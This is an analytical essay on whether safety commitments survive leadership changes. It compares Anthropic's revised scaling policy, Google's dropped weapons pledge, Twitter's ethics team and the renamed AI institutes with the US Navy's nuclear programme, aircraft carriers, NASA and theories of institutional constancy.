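The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed the safeguards that the company thought the whole industry would need for more dangerous models, including security strong enough to stop thieves backed by most governments. But the company wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic still promised to delay highly capable models if it had a clear lead and no competitor would soon catch up, or if all the relevant competitors could show that they had contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic had not matched them. It also kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with looser ones that it tightens if rivals are careful or far behind.

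Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. This gave it a weak case for asking others to slow down.
- American politics had moved toward competitiveness and growth, and away from regulating AI for safety.
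- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also felt that incentives were putting pressure on the company's judgment of risk. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and admitting that a model had crossed one would have triggered requirements they saw no way to meet without perhaps years of delay. He argued that stopping alone would be a mistake if less careful developers carried on.

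This was an informed reversal, since few people can have known better than Karnofsky why the old rule existed. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer and had been pushing for the change for about a year.

### Was it a broken promise?

Much of the argument since then has been about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal of these policies, and that METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself, and takes "significant responsibility" for the change.

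Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He excepted Karnofsky, whose statements he thought had been consistent. Habryka also pointed to an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, dismissed a critic who had called the conditions for a pause unclear. Hubinger answered that the text had made those conditions clear, and that he had never claimed the text could not change. He agreed that people should now trust such policies less, because they had depended on governments turning them into law.

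Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but that announcing the change was much better than quietly ignoring the promises later. Karnofsky described the change as ordinary learning. Another critic disagreed, arguing that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the pause itself. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

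Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive about it. They think keeping the promise to pause while using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding. They were most concerned that, without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic in weakening their promises but not in adding public reports on risk.

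The critics seem right that Anthropic gave up something important. The old text allowed revisions, but a company that advertises a pause as its policy's most notable feature can't reasonably expect outsiders to treat it as provisional. Karnofsky may still be right that the new policy will reduce risk more than the old one, but the classification of this case depends only on whether the promise weakened.

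Two people who resigned from Anthropic also commented on its standards. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, wrote in February 2026 about repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let values govern actions under pressure. In September, Jacob Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In these statements, neither person blamed a particular change of lead.

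Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In the July version, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the two situations it had listed. That wording leaves the decision to whoever is in charge. Anthropic also narrowed access to completely unredacted risk reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, citing growth and the sensitivity of some material.

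### Google's ethics team and its weapons pledge

In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Jeff Dean led its AI research at the time.

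Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. That month Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, took charge of the team as part of a larger group working on responsible AI.

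By some measures, Google's commitment then grew. Croak said in 2021 that the company planned to double her group to 200 researchers, and in 2022 Google adopted a skin tone scale developed with the sociologist Ellis Monk to check that its products worked for people with darker skin. But the team had lost two leads who were willing to publish criticism of a technology central to Google's business, and other researchers left in protest. Judged by staff numbers, the change would look like an improvement, even though the team might have published fewer papers that embarrassed Google.

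One of the old leads' practices spread after they left. In 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Google continued to publish them, and its competitors published them too. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised model cards for significant new models. Because the practice had become common across the industry, its survival no longer depended on who led one team.

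Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, while Pichai was still chief executive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the new principles. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Under the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but did not rule out particular uses.

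The removal of Gebru and Mitchell is a poor explanation for the withdrawal of Google's pledge, because neither of them controlled it and they had been gone for four years. The man who announced the pledge was still in charge when the company withdrew it. Hassabis had become responsible for much of Google's AI research in 2023, which could count as a change of technical lead. But he is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, since he had signed his own public pledge in 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Google cited competition and national security, which would have put pressure on any lead.

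### Twitter's two changes at the top

Rumman Chowdhury became director of Twitter's machine learning ethics team in early 2021. The team examined the company's algorithms and published unflattering results, including that the photo-cropping tool favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter largely stopped using the tool. The team also offered prizes to outsiders who found further bias.

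In November 2021 Parag Agrawal replaced Jack Dorsey as Twitter's chief executive, and Rumman Chowdhury's ethics team continued its work. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, dismissed Agrawal and cut about half the staff within days. Chowdhury and almost all of her team lost their jobs.

The comparison is informative because both changes of leader happened at Twitter within a single year. Agrawal had been the company's chief technology officer and had no obvious reason to end the work. Musk was an outsider who had large debts from buying the company and different views about its purpose. The team survived only the first change, so a change of leader alone can't explain the different outcomes.

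Chowdhury's departure is also a poor explanation for the end of the team, because the new owner removed the lead and the team together. No successor inherited their unfinished work, so even an excellent handover document would have had no recipient.

### The American and British institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in early 2024 and left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticised the use of safety as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still work with companies to test for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but it would also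 defend American companies against foreign rules that the government considered burdensome.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed. Oliver Ilott was its director when the name changed, and Adam Beaumont, who had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ, later replaced him as interim director.

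*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the new names as part of a wider retreat, in which checking for catastrophic risk before a model's release stopped being the main public theme. It acknowledges that each change had its own cause, and reports that outside testing grew over the same period, with the British institute among the bodies that gained more access to models before release.

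An institute's new name is weak evidence that its work has changed. The British institute gave less attention to bias but expanded its testing for severe dangers. Someone who mainly cared about discrimination would reasonably say that its commitment had weakened, while someone worried about biological weapons might say it had strengthened. The American change was broader because the government altered the institute's stated purpose as well as its list of subjects. Even there, a test for dangerous biological abilities could be just as good under the new name.

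### Comparing the cases

In this table, the lead is the person or body with the final say over the commitment. At Anthropic, that is Amodei for the whole period, except that the officer who shares the decision changed in October 2024.

| | Commitment weakened | Commitment held or grew stronger |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead changed** | Twitter's ethics team after Musk's purchase, 2022; Google's Ethical AI team, in its freedom to criticise, 2020–21; the US institute's remit, 2025 | Anthropic's core commitment after Kaplan became officer, 2024–25; Twitter's ethics team under Agrawal, 2021–22; Britain's testing for severe risks, 2024–25 |
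| **Lead did not change** | Google's weapons and surveillance pledge, 2025; Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025–26 |

The table gives evidence that a commitment can weaken without a new lead (lower left cell) and that a new lead doesn't necessarily weaken commitments (upper right cell). OpenAI arguably belongs in the lower left cell too, since Altman was chief executive when it loosened its framework in 2025.

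The cases in both cells could be classified differently. If Karnofsky and Hassabis count as the technical leads, both lower-left cases move up a row, and every weakening in the table then follows a change of lead. This reading seems less natural, because Amodei could have refused the new policy and Pichai could have kept the pledge. It also makes the theory nearly impossible to refute, because in any large company somebody important will have arrived recently.

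The cases in the upper right are not very demanding tests. Kaplan and Agrawal were insiders who had worked closely with the people they replaced, and Agrawal was in the job for less than a year. Anthropic's commitment survived Kaplan's appointment in its main wording and in the decision to switch on ASL-3, but with the wider exception for rivals. The British institute kept many of the same staff. These cases show that commitments can survive a friendly succession, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a hostile successor arrives. Twitter is the clearest example of a hostile succession, and the team there lasted less than two weeks.

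The sacrifice a commitment requires may explain more than the change of lead does. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped the promise that might have forced it to stop later. Google's pledge was becoming more expensive as governments bought more AI for defence. On this view, a commitment is most at risk when keeping it is about to require a sacrifice, whoever is in charge. This is only a hypothesis, since it comes from the same cases it explains.

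*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the same six questions to compare six ways of governing AI. Rost concludes that so few cases allow "pattern identification, not causal inference". The arrangements covering the most capable AI also tended to have the weakest institutions, so he could not say which of these caused the problems. Similarly, the worst losses here followed changes of lead that came with a new owner or a new government, so it is hard to separate the effects of these changes.

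Selection is a further problem, because journalists write about broken promises and dramatic departures much more often than about promises quietly kept. Suppose that 40 AI organisations change their lead, 80 do not, and a quarter of each group weaken a commitment, so changing the lead makes no difference. Suppose also that the press reports all 10 weakenings that follow a change, half of the 20 others, and a tenth of the cases where commitments held. A reader would then see weakening in 10 of 13 organisations with a new lead (77%) and in 10 of 16 without one (63%), a difference due entirely to reporters watching new leads more closely.

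A fairer test would choose the commitments before anyone knew what would happen to them. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with safety frameworks, including Anthropic. A researcher could list every commitment in those frameworks on one date, record who could change each one, and check them all again after three years, including those nobody had written about.

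## How the US Navy keeps its standards through changes of command

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, for more than thirty years. His office designed the reactors for submarines and surface ships, and he personally interviewed the officers who wanted to operate them. When President Reagan directed him to retire in late 1981, he was in his early eighties and, according to The New York Review of Books, the oldest full-time federal employee.

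Naval Reactors kept its standards partly by keeping its people for decades. American aircraft carriers keep theirs even though almost everyone on board, including the captain, leaves within a few years. Both have good safety records, so neither long service nor constant rotation can be the whole explanation.

### What Rickover left behind

Rickover did not train a successor. In the foreword to the official history *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), a former submarine officer writes that Rickover got rid of each potential heir as soon as he identified one. *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality* (Schratz, 1983) makes the same accusation. Rickover doubted that the programme would succeed without his constant pressure.

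Some of Rickover's safety philosophy was built into the ships, however, where it protected crews whoever ran the programme. Early on, he decided that nobody in the programme would receive more radiation than civilian authorities allowed for civilians. This required heavy shielding, and he kept it when a chief of the Navy's Bureau of Ships proposed reducing it in 1957 to save weight. After almost 25 years, the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, could still meet the radiation standards, although they had become stricter.

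Rickover also gave up control of crew examinations on nuclear ships, which he would have preferred to keep. His headquarters staff used to conduct them, but by 1964 the number of ships was becoming too large for the staff to examine each one every two years. They devised a plan for boards of nuclear-trained officers from the fleet to take over. Rickover was reluctant to trust another group with safety, so he chose every board member and received a copy of every report.

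According to Duncan, the board that examined a submarine consisted of three former engineer officers and a captain who had commanded a submarine. The board read the ship's records, watched the crew respond to drills such as a sudden reactor shutdown, questioned sailors and officers, and graded the ship in six categories. Members who disagreed had to give their reasons and either persuade the others or be persuaded. If a ship did worse than before, its captain had to write to Rickover with specific corrections, not promises to try harder.

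By the time Rickover left, a new director could take over this system without knowing every crew personally. Choosing good examiners still took judgment, but by then many officers had been through the examinations and knew the standard.

### The succession of 1982

Admiral Kinnaird McKee, who replaced Rickover, had worked on Rickover's staff in the mid-1960s before commanding a submarine. He described the succession in interviews with the naval historian David Winkler, which the Naval Historical Foundation published as an oral history (Winkler, 2001).

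The secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, suggested that McKee spend six months as Rickover's deputy to learn the job. McKee refused because he wanted to take over as soon as possible. "The landscape is littered with heirs apparent to senior jobs," he recalled answering, and he knew Rickover well enough to expect the same fate. Rickover may also have suspected McKee of being part of a plot to force him out. The two men therefore had almost none of the overlap that usually helps a successor learn what isn't written down.

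McKee could learn much of it from the staff instead. Naval Reactors had 22 section heads in Washington, responsible for subjects such as metallurgy, reactor design and refuelling, and more than fifty people had direct access to the director. McKee kept this arrangement. He greatly feared that senior staff would resign over the way the administration had treated Rickover. They could have earned far more elsewhere, and one section head turned down an offer of over $300,000 a year from a British company. McKee told Winkler that he lost "almost zero" staff. The exceptions were a few young people and Rickover's deputy, who moved to another post in the Department of Energy. McKee thought the others stayed because they soon believed that he would keep the programme's basic principles.

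McKee gave this account of his own success about 18 years later, and a colleague who resented the change might tell it differently. But keeping the staff plausibly mattered more than a long handover. In the study of ambulance crews, departures caused about twice as much forgetting as lack of practice did, and Naval Reactors had hardly any departures.

McKee also fought off an attempt to supervise him. A retired colleague of Rickover's proposed that McKee report to a group of advisers, which the colleague would chair. The secretary of energy had no technical background and wanted some way to be confident in the work. McKee answered that a secretary without confidence in him should find another officer. His refusal protected the programme's independence, but the secretary's worry was reasonable, and an incompetent director could have given the same answer.

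### From custom to statute

Before 1982 the director's powers rested mostly on custom. McKee said that the only organisation chart he knew of was in Chinese. He helped write down the existing practice before he became director, and he wanted Congress to make it law.

Supporters first tried quietly adding the text to an unrelated bill on captured German war art, but lobbyists for defence companies noticed and defeated it. The Navy's two nuclear shipbuilders had fought Rickover bitterly over cost claims and hoped that, without him, his office would become more like the rest of the Navy. Lehman offered to ask Reagan for an executive order instead. This was quicker because it needed no vote in Congress, but a later president could revoke it.

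The stated purpose of Executive Order 12344, which took effect on 1 February 1982, is to preserve "the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the naval nuclear propulsion programme (Reagan Library, 1982). One director leads the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The president must approve the appointment. The term is eight years unless the secretaries of the Navy and of energy agree to shorten or extend it. The director is responsible for reactor safety and has direct access to both secretaries.

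The experience requirement makes directors less likely to reverse a rule they don't understand, because someone who has worked with naval reactors will probably know why most of the rules exist. It does much less to stop a director who understands a rule from reversing it. The long term of office gives directors time to see the results of their decisions, and neither secretary acting alone can cut it short because a director delayed a ship.

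In October 1984, Congress wrote into law that the order "shall remain in force until changed by law", so a president can no longer revoke it alone. The provision is in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*. McKee remembered getting it passed in the next budget cycle, but it took more than two and a half years, so his other details also deserve some caution.

The sentence has since survived several reorganisations. In 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that later struggled to make Fogbank, and placed the energy department's half of Naval Reactors inside it. The U.S. Code shows that the same law kept the order in force. Congress moved the 1984 provision to a different act in 2003. On 18 December 2025 it repealed that version and restated it among the laws on the armed forces, where section 6102 of Title 10 now contains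 the same sentence. The move changed nothing of substance, but if Congress had repealed the old section without restating it, the programme would have lost one of its main legal protections in what looked like tidying up.

McKee credited the statute with stopping political appointees in the Clinton administration who wanted to alter parts of the programme. But the statute did not require him to serve his full term, and he retired in October 1988, about a year early, so that his successor would be in place before the presidential election.

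McKee had chosen his successor, Bruce DeMars, well in advance. He had seen DeMars tell the head of the Navy that a proposed submarine was unacceptable. DeMars had also refused a Navy secretary's request to change a list of promotions, on the grounds that the change was illegal, and McKee admired him for it. Rickover had removed people who might replace him, but McKee spent years making sure that DeMars would be available to take over.

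### Reversing Rickover on simulators

When Winkler suggested that McKee's philosophy was to minimise change, McKee replied that the principles he inherited had stayed the same but the daily work had changed a great deal. His clearest reversal concerned simulators.

Rickover opposed using simulators to train reactor operators. He believed that trainees might treat a simulator as a game because they knew nothing bad could happen. Duncan confirms that Rickover had this concern at the time. In August 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, Rickover warned utility executives about the dangers of relying on simulators.

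McKee told Winkler that "Admiral Rickover was right" and that training on a real reactor was clearly more serious. But he had noticed that even the best operators had never seen what their instruments would show in a serious accident. Some submarine captains were also reluctant to practise complicated emergencies under the Arctic ice, where a mistake could leave them without propulsion.

He first had a laboratory build a training device small enough to fit through a submarine's hatch. An instructor chose an emergency and asked each sailor what the instruments would do. The instructor started the simulation only after the sailors had answered, so a sailor who had guessed could not hide it. The device was not interactive, which limited what it could teach but also made it less like a game. Naval Reactors later added full-scale simulators and continued to train people on real reactors.

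| Question | McKee's answer |
|---|---|
| What was the old constraint? | Do not use simulators to train operators |
| Why did it exist? | People may not take training seriously when nothing can go wrong |
| Was that reason still good? | Yes |
| What did it leave out? | Operators had never seen the signs of a serious accident |
| What did he do? | Added simulators and kept the training on real reactors |

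McKee understood the reason for Rickover's constraint on simulators when he reversed it, and he kept the practice it was meant to protect, which was training on real reactors. A director who knew only that Rickover disliked simulators might have attributed this to an old man's distrust of new technology and replaced some of the expensive hours on real reactors with cheaper simulator training.

There are no figures on whether the simulators made the fleet safer. McKee may also have remembered his reasoning as tidier than it was.

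McKee also revived cooperation with the Royal Navy, which Rickover had let fade, partly because the British were about to retire a test reactor on which the two navies could study serious damage. The American programme had never had a serious reactor accident, and McKee saw that it therefore had little first-hand experience of one. He also had staff run experiments on an old submarine to find out what happens in a major steam leak.

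### The comparison with NASA

After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with Naval Reactors and with SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to prevent submarines from flooding and help them recover if they do. The Navy created SUBSAFE two months after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in April 1963. The Navy restricted a submarine's depth and manoeuvres until inspectors had independently recertified it.

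The board counted more than 5,500 years of reactor operation in the nuclear fleet without a reactor accident. That record is strong evidence of safety, unlike the shuttle's early successes. If the chance of an accident had been constant and higher than about one in 1,800 per reactor per year, the chance of having no accidents over that time would have been less than 5%.

The board found that Naval Reactors preserved knowledge through four practices that NASA lacked. The director serves a long term. The programme keeps a history of the reasons for every technical requirement. Senior headquarters staff regularly take posts in the field. The director and staff discuss past and current problems at open meetings. The board called eight years the minimum term for a director, which is not quite right, because McKee retired early.

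The recorded reasons are the closest equivalent to the decision records that software engineers recommend. The board did not report how often anyone reads them, and engineers elsewhere have left good records unread. But the other practices give engineers a practical reason to find out why a requirement exists, because they may have to defend it at an open meeting or apply it in a shipyard the next year.

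Naval Reactors also learned from other organizations' accidents. Between 1996 and 2003, it ran a seminar on the loss of *Challenger* that trained more than 5,000 of its people. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session. The board found that NASA had not used any of its own past accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

SUBSAFE differed from NASA most in how it handled exceptions. A submarine programme manager who wanted to relax a requirement needed approval from both the organisation with final authority over technical requirements and the one that checked compliance. Neither was responsible for the manager's budget or schedule. NASA's written requirements were equally clear but easier to waive, and the shuttle programme controlled both the engineering and the safety work. The Navy's rules would have made it harder to get a waiver like the one that let the shuttle fly without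 a full backup in its O-ring joint, although two approvals help little if both organisations share a mistaken belief.

The board acknowledged that the Navy's programmes differ from NASA's in size, complexity and mission. Naval Reactors had also built many broadly similar reactors, while NASA had a handful of shuttles that flew a few times a year. The comparison is good evidence that separate technical authority can work, but it does not show how much of the Navy's record came from that authority and how much from technology that tolerated errors better.

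### A ship that replaces its crew

The carriers' long improvement in safety since the 1950s is all the more surprising because their crews are young and stay only briefly. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) tried to explain how the carriers manage this. They followed two carriers, *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*, through training and across the Pacific under a total of four captains, and talked to sailors of all ranks. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a new carrier, *Theodore Roosevelt*.

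The researchers found that half the officers changed every year, and almost the whole crew about every forty months. New people kept arriving even while the ship was deployed. Little of what the crew needed to know was written down. The manuals explained individual tasks in detail, but not how to combine them to run the ship. Officers on *Carl Vinson* had tried to introduce a computer system that would have needed almost complete knowledge of how the ship ran, and the researchers judged this close to impossible.

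Rochlin and colleagues identified three mechanisms that carried the knowledge over:

- Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, often spent many years in one line of work and moved between similar ships.
- Many officers and some of the crew had already served on another carrier, though usually in a different job.
- People left and arrived a few at a time, so continuity broke only when the ship went in for a major refit.

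The value of staggered turnover is easy to underrate. If a crew turns over evenly in 40 months, one person in 40 leaves each month, and the average crew member has been aboard for 20 months. A new sailor therefore joins a ship where nearly everyone else has been doing the work for a while. If the whole crew left at once, their replacements would have nobody to learn from.

All three mechanisms depended on constant training. A typical lieutenant commander was learning the current job, teaching juniors and preparing for the next post at once. The researchers thought this had an advantage over a stable workforce, which can become bored and careless. Young officers arrived with new ideas, old chiefs defended the established way, and the arguments kept people examining their procedures. This resembles March's simulation, in which moderate turnover helped an organisation correct its mistakes. On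 the carriers, however, a newcomer's idea usually had to be shown to work on one ship before others adopted it.

Rotation meant that officers often left a job just as they had become good at it, and that useful improvements disappeared before anyone could establish them. A strong captain could also change a ship's character and the way it operated. Leaders still mattered on the carriers, but many people below the captain knew how the work should be done.

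The Navy also gave even the lowest-ranking sailor the authority and the duty to halt flying, so it did not rely on the captain to stop dangerous work. Superiors might review the decision afterwards, but they did not punish honest mistakes and often publicly congratulated a sailor who had been right. A new captain would find it awkward to take this authority away, because hundreds of sailors had already learned to expect it.

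The routine also included other checks. Before each landing, crews set four engines that controlled the cables for stopping the aircraft, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening for a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that there had been six or seven serious errors of this kind in the whole fleet in twenty years. The researchers put the rate at about one in a million settings.

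### When continuity breaks

The best evidence in the study comes from times when a ship lacked some of these advantages. A new carrier leaving the shipyard had no experienced crew of its own and had to learn even how to park aircraft efficiently on its deck. Its designers had made this harder by placing the model used to plan the parking at right angles to the real deck. One of the researchers tried a similar model and jammed the deck so badly that clearing it would have required pushing an aircraft into the sea.

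On another carrier, the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from the workup, the training period before a deployment. The crew had to finish training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise. They completed it with some help from referees who adjusted the evaluation, but the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. They add in a note that *Enterprise* had recently run aground off San Diego, and that combining two usually separate exercises may have contributed.

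These comparisons are informal. Nobody compared near-accident counts from the shortened workup and a normal one, and the researchers knew which ship had lost the two weeks. Still, the Navy, the rules and the kind of crew were the same as usual, so too little practice is a likely explanation.

The researchers also described the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it was not ready until the problem was serious. They warned that if budgets shrank, crews would probably try to do the same work with less training instead of refusing.

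### Failures in both designs

Something similar happened on smaller ships thirty years later. In June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August another destroyer, USS *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. The Government Accountability Office reported that year that 37% of the proficiency certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. The ships were so busy that they had no dedicated training periods.

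The *McCain* is a particularly difficult case for the rotation design. Some of the sailors handling its steering were on loan from a cruiser with different controls. Experience from other ships is one of the mechanisms praised in the carrier study, but these sailors had experience with the wrong equipment. The crew believed they had lost steering when they had transferred it to another station. Investigators blamed insufficient training on the system, among other failures.

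Rotation therefore spreads good habits only when ships are sufficiently alike or newcomers have time to learn the differences. The Navy had been cutting that time for years. In 2003 it replaced most of the initial classroom training for new surface-ship officers with computer discs to study on board, and it later had to restore some of the teaching.

The nuclear Navy has had serious lapses too. In 2007 it discovered that sailors on the submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2010 it dismissed the captain of USS *Memphis* after sailors there cheated on training exams. In 2014 it announced that it was expelling at least 34 sailors over cheating that had gone on for at least seven years at a reactor training site in South Carolina.

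None of these lapses caused a reactor accident, and the punishments suggest that senior officers still cared about the rules. But examinations are one of the main ways Naval Reactors passes on its standards, and for years some of the people it relied on to train others had qualified dishonestly. The director's eight-year term did not prevent this. A demanding organisation may find this kind of failure harder to detect, because a sailor who expects severe criticism for a bad mark has more reason to cheat.

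### Did the researchers study only successes?

Rochlin and colleagues chose to study carriers, an electricity network and air traffic control because these seemed to perform so well. Like other high-reliability research, their study started from good safety records, and it did not look at any dangerous organisations. We would learn little from finding that nine out of ten safe organisations let junior staff stop work if nine out of ten dangerous ones did so too.

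The researchers were also guests of the Navy. They thanked it as their "gracious host" in a Navy journal and argued that carriers needed enough money for training at sea. Their observations may be accurate, but they had less reason than an accident investigator to look for what the officers would prefer to hide. They called their conclusions preliminary.

The political scientist Scott Sagan took the opposite approach in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He searched the history of American nuclear weapons, another field with an apparently excellent record, for near-accidents. He found many, including some that safeguards had helped cause, and concluded that the record owed more to luck than high-reliability researchers would expect. His evidence fit more closely with normal accident theory, which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems.

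The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found high-reliability research "extremely useful" in describing the culture that NASA should have. It also took a warning from normal accident theory that each added safeguard makes a system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail.

The carrier study warned in advance that training time was essential, and the destroyers that collided in 2017 lacked it, so their collisions can fairly be read as support for the study. But if every organisation that has an accident is then judged not to have been highly reliable, no accident could ever count against the theory.

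### What a young AI company could borrow

Leading AI companies have some of what made Naval Reactors work. A fairly small group of people holds much of the expertise at each, and some companies still have the founders who set their safety philosophy. They lack Naval Reactors' statute, its director's fixed term and the legal requirement that the director understand the technology. OpenAI's Preparedness team had three heads in less than three years. If the first head had received an eight-year term in late 2023, it would run until late 2031.

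Rickover's programme did face competition. The Soviet Union built very fast submarines with reactors cooled by liquid metal, and critics called Naval Reactors stubborn for not doing the same. Naval Reactors had already tried a liquid-metal reactor and gone back to water. McKee told Winkler that a crew could not repair a liquid-metal leak at sea, and that an uncontrolled one could kill everybody on board. He and Rickover could refuse to follow a riskier rival partly because Congress paid for the programme and the Navy had nowhere else to buy its reactors. An AI company that refuses to follow a riskier rival may lose customers and investors within months.

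AI also changes much faster than naval reactors. The Navy's thousands of combined years of reactor operation are evidence of safety because the reactors stayed similar enough for experience with earlier ones to apply to later ones. If a company releases a much more capable model every few months, a clean record with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one, and the company needs to check more often whether the recorded reasons for a safeguard still hold.

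In other ways an AI company looks more like a carrier. Its staff are young, many move on quickly, and they learn much of the work by doing it. People also move between companies, as John Schulman did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. But carriers belong to one navy that wants its ships to learn from each other, while AI companies compete and keep many of their methods secret. AI companies also have no real equivalent of chief petty officers, who are rewarded for decades of skill in the same work. A good safety engineer is likely to become a manager or get an offer from a competitor.

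Several people may also leave at once. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after both its leaders left in the same month. A company cannot forbid people to resign, but it can keep a team in place until another has learned its work, and it can repeat its safety training before the next release when several experienced people leave.

The most important difference may be age. The carriers that Rochlin and colleagues admired had been learning to handle jets for more than thirty years, and the Navy's heavy aircraft losses of 1954 came early in that period. The researchers expected the Soviet Navy, which was then fitting out its first large carrier, to need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and to lose some lives on the way unless it was remarkably lucky. A young AI company can quickly copy an experienced organisation's rules, but copying them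 will not give its people the experience they need to apply them well.

Rickover thought civilian companies could adopt more of his approach than they believed. After Three Mile Island, some electricity executives told him it would not fit their organisations. He wrote to President Carter that his programme's discipline depended on choosing capable people and holding them accountable, not on military authority. He could point to Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania that his office had designed. According to Duncan, he kept a full-time representative there who could shut the reactor down. One executive disliked the idea of giving an outsider that power. Rickover replied that his representative had used it only twice since 1957, and a manager from the company that ran the plant agreed the arrangement had not been a burden.

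## Rules that bind the next leader

Naval Reactors kept its structure partly because Congress wrote Executive Order 12344 into law. Most technical leads who want to bind their successors have to rely on something weaker. Todd La Porte and Ann Keller asked in 1996 what could hold an organisation to its promises when the harm from breaking them might take decades to appear. La Porte's essay in *NASA Cultures* (2006) explains that the usual threat of punishment doesn't work in such cases because the people responsible may have retired, moved on or died before anyone discovers the damage.

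### Will and capacity

La Porte and Keller's conditions for institutional constancy fall into two groups. Four of them sustain the will to keep a commitment:

- A written goal of keeping to the spirit of the original agreement, which later generations can use to hold their leaders to account.
- Senior people who publicly support the commitment and ask staff to help keep it.
- Internal norms that survive a change of leader. La Porte thought the US Marine Corps and some public health bodies probably had such norms, but nobody had worked out how they produced them.
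- Outside "watchers", such as regulators and citizens' groups, with enough money and access to protest if new leaders waver.

La Porte gives examples of watchers with good access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two or three inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, where they can see nearly all the plant's information and attend its review meetings. On aircraft carriers, nuclear engineering officers report problems both to the captain and directly to a headquarters office in Washington. A captain who wanted to ignore a reactor problem would know that headquarters had already heard about it.

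The other four conditions give an organisation the capacity to keep its commitment:

- Skilled staff and administrators, with rewards for work that may benefit only their successors.
- Resources for passing on knowledge. La Porte suggests that some members of each future generation should already be working in the current one.
- Analysts who study how today's decisions will affect what the organisation can do later, and whose views carry weight.
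- The ability to detect the early signs of failure, and money to fix what they reveal.

An organisation can want to do safety work but lack the means, or the reverse. OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to do the work but had no way to obtain the chips it had been promised.

The evidence for this list is weak. La Porte found "almost nothing insightful in the literature" about making institutions more constant. He and his colleagues had spent nearly ten years observing three large systems that already worked well, but they did not learn how those systems had become reliable. He also called the conditions very demanding and costly, and expected leaders to consider them mainly when outsiders insisted.

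### Planning for failure

A committee of the National Academies faced the same problem with land that the US Department of Energy had contaminated while making nuclear weapons. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) concluded that only a few of the sites could become clean enough for unrestricted use. At the others, someone would have to monitor the waste and restrict what people did nearby, in some cases for thousands of years. The committee cited La Porte and Keller's argument for constancy, but it also found that "Institutional Controls Will Fail", possibly soon.

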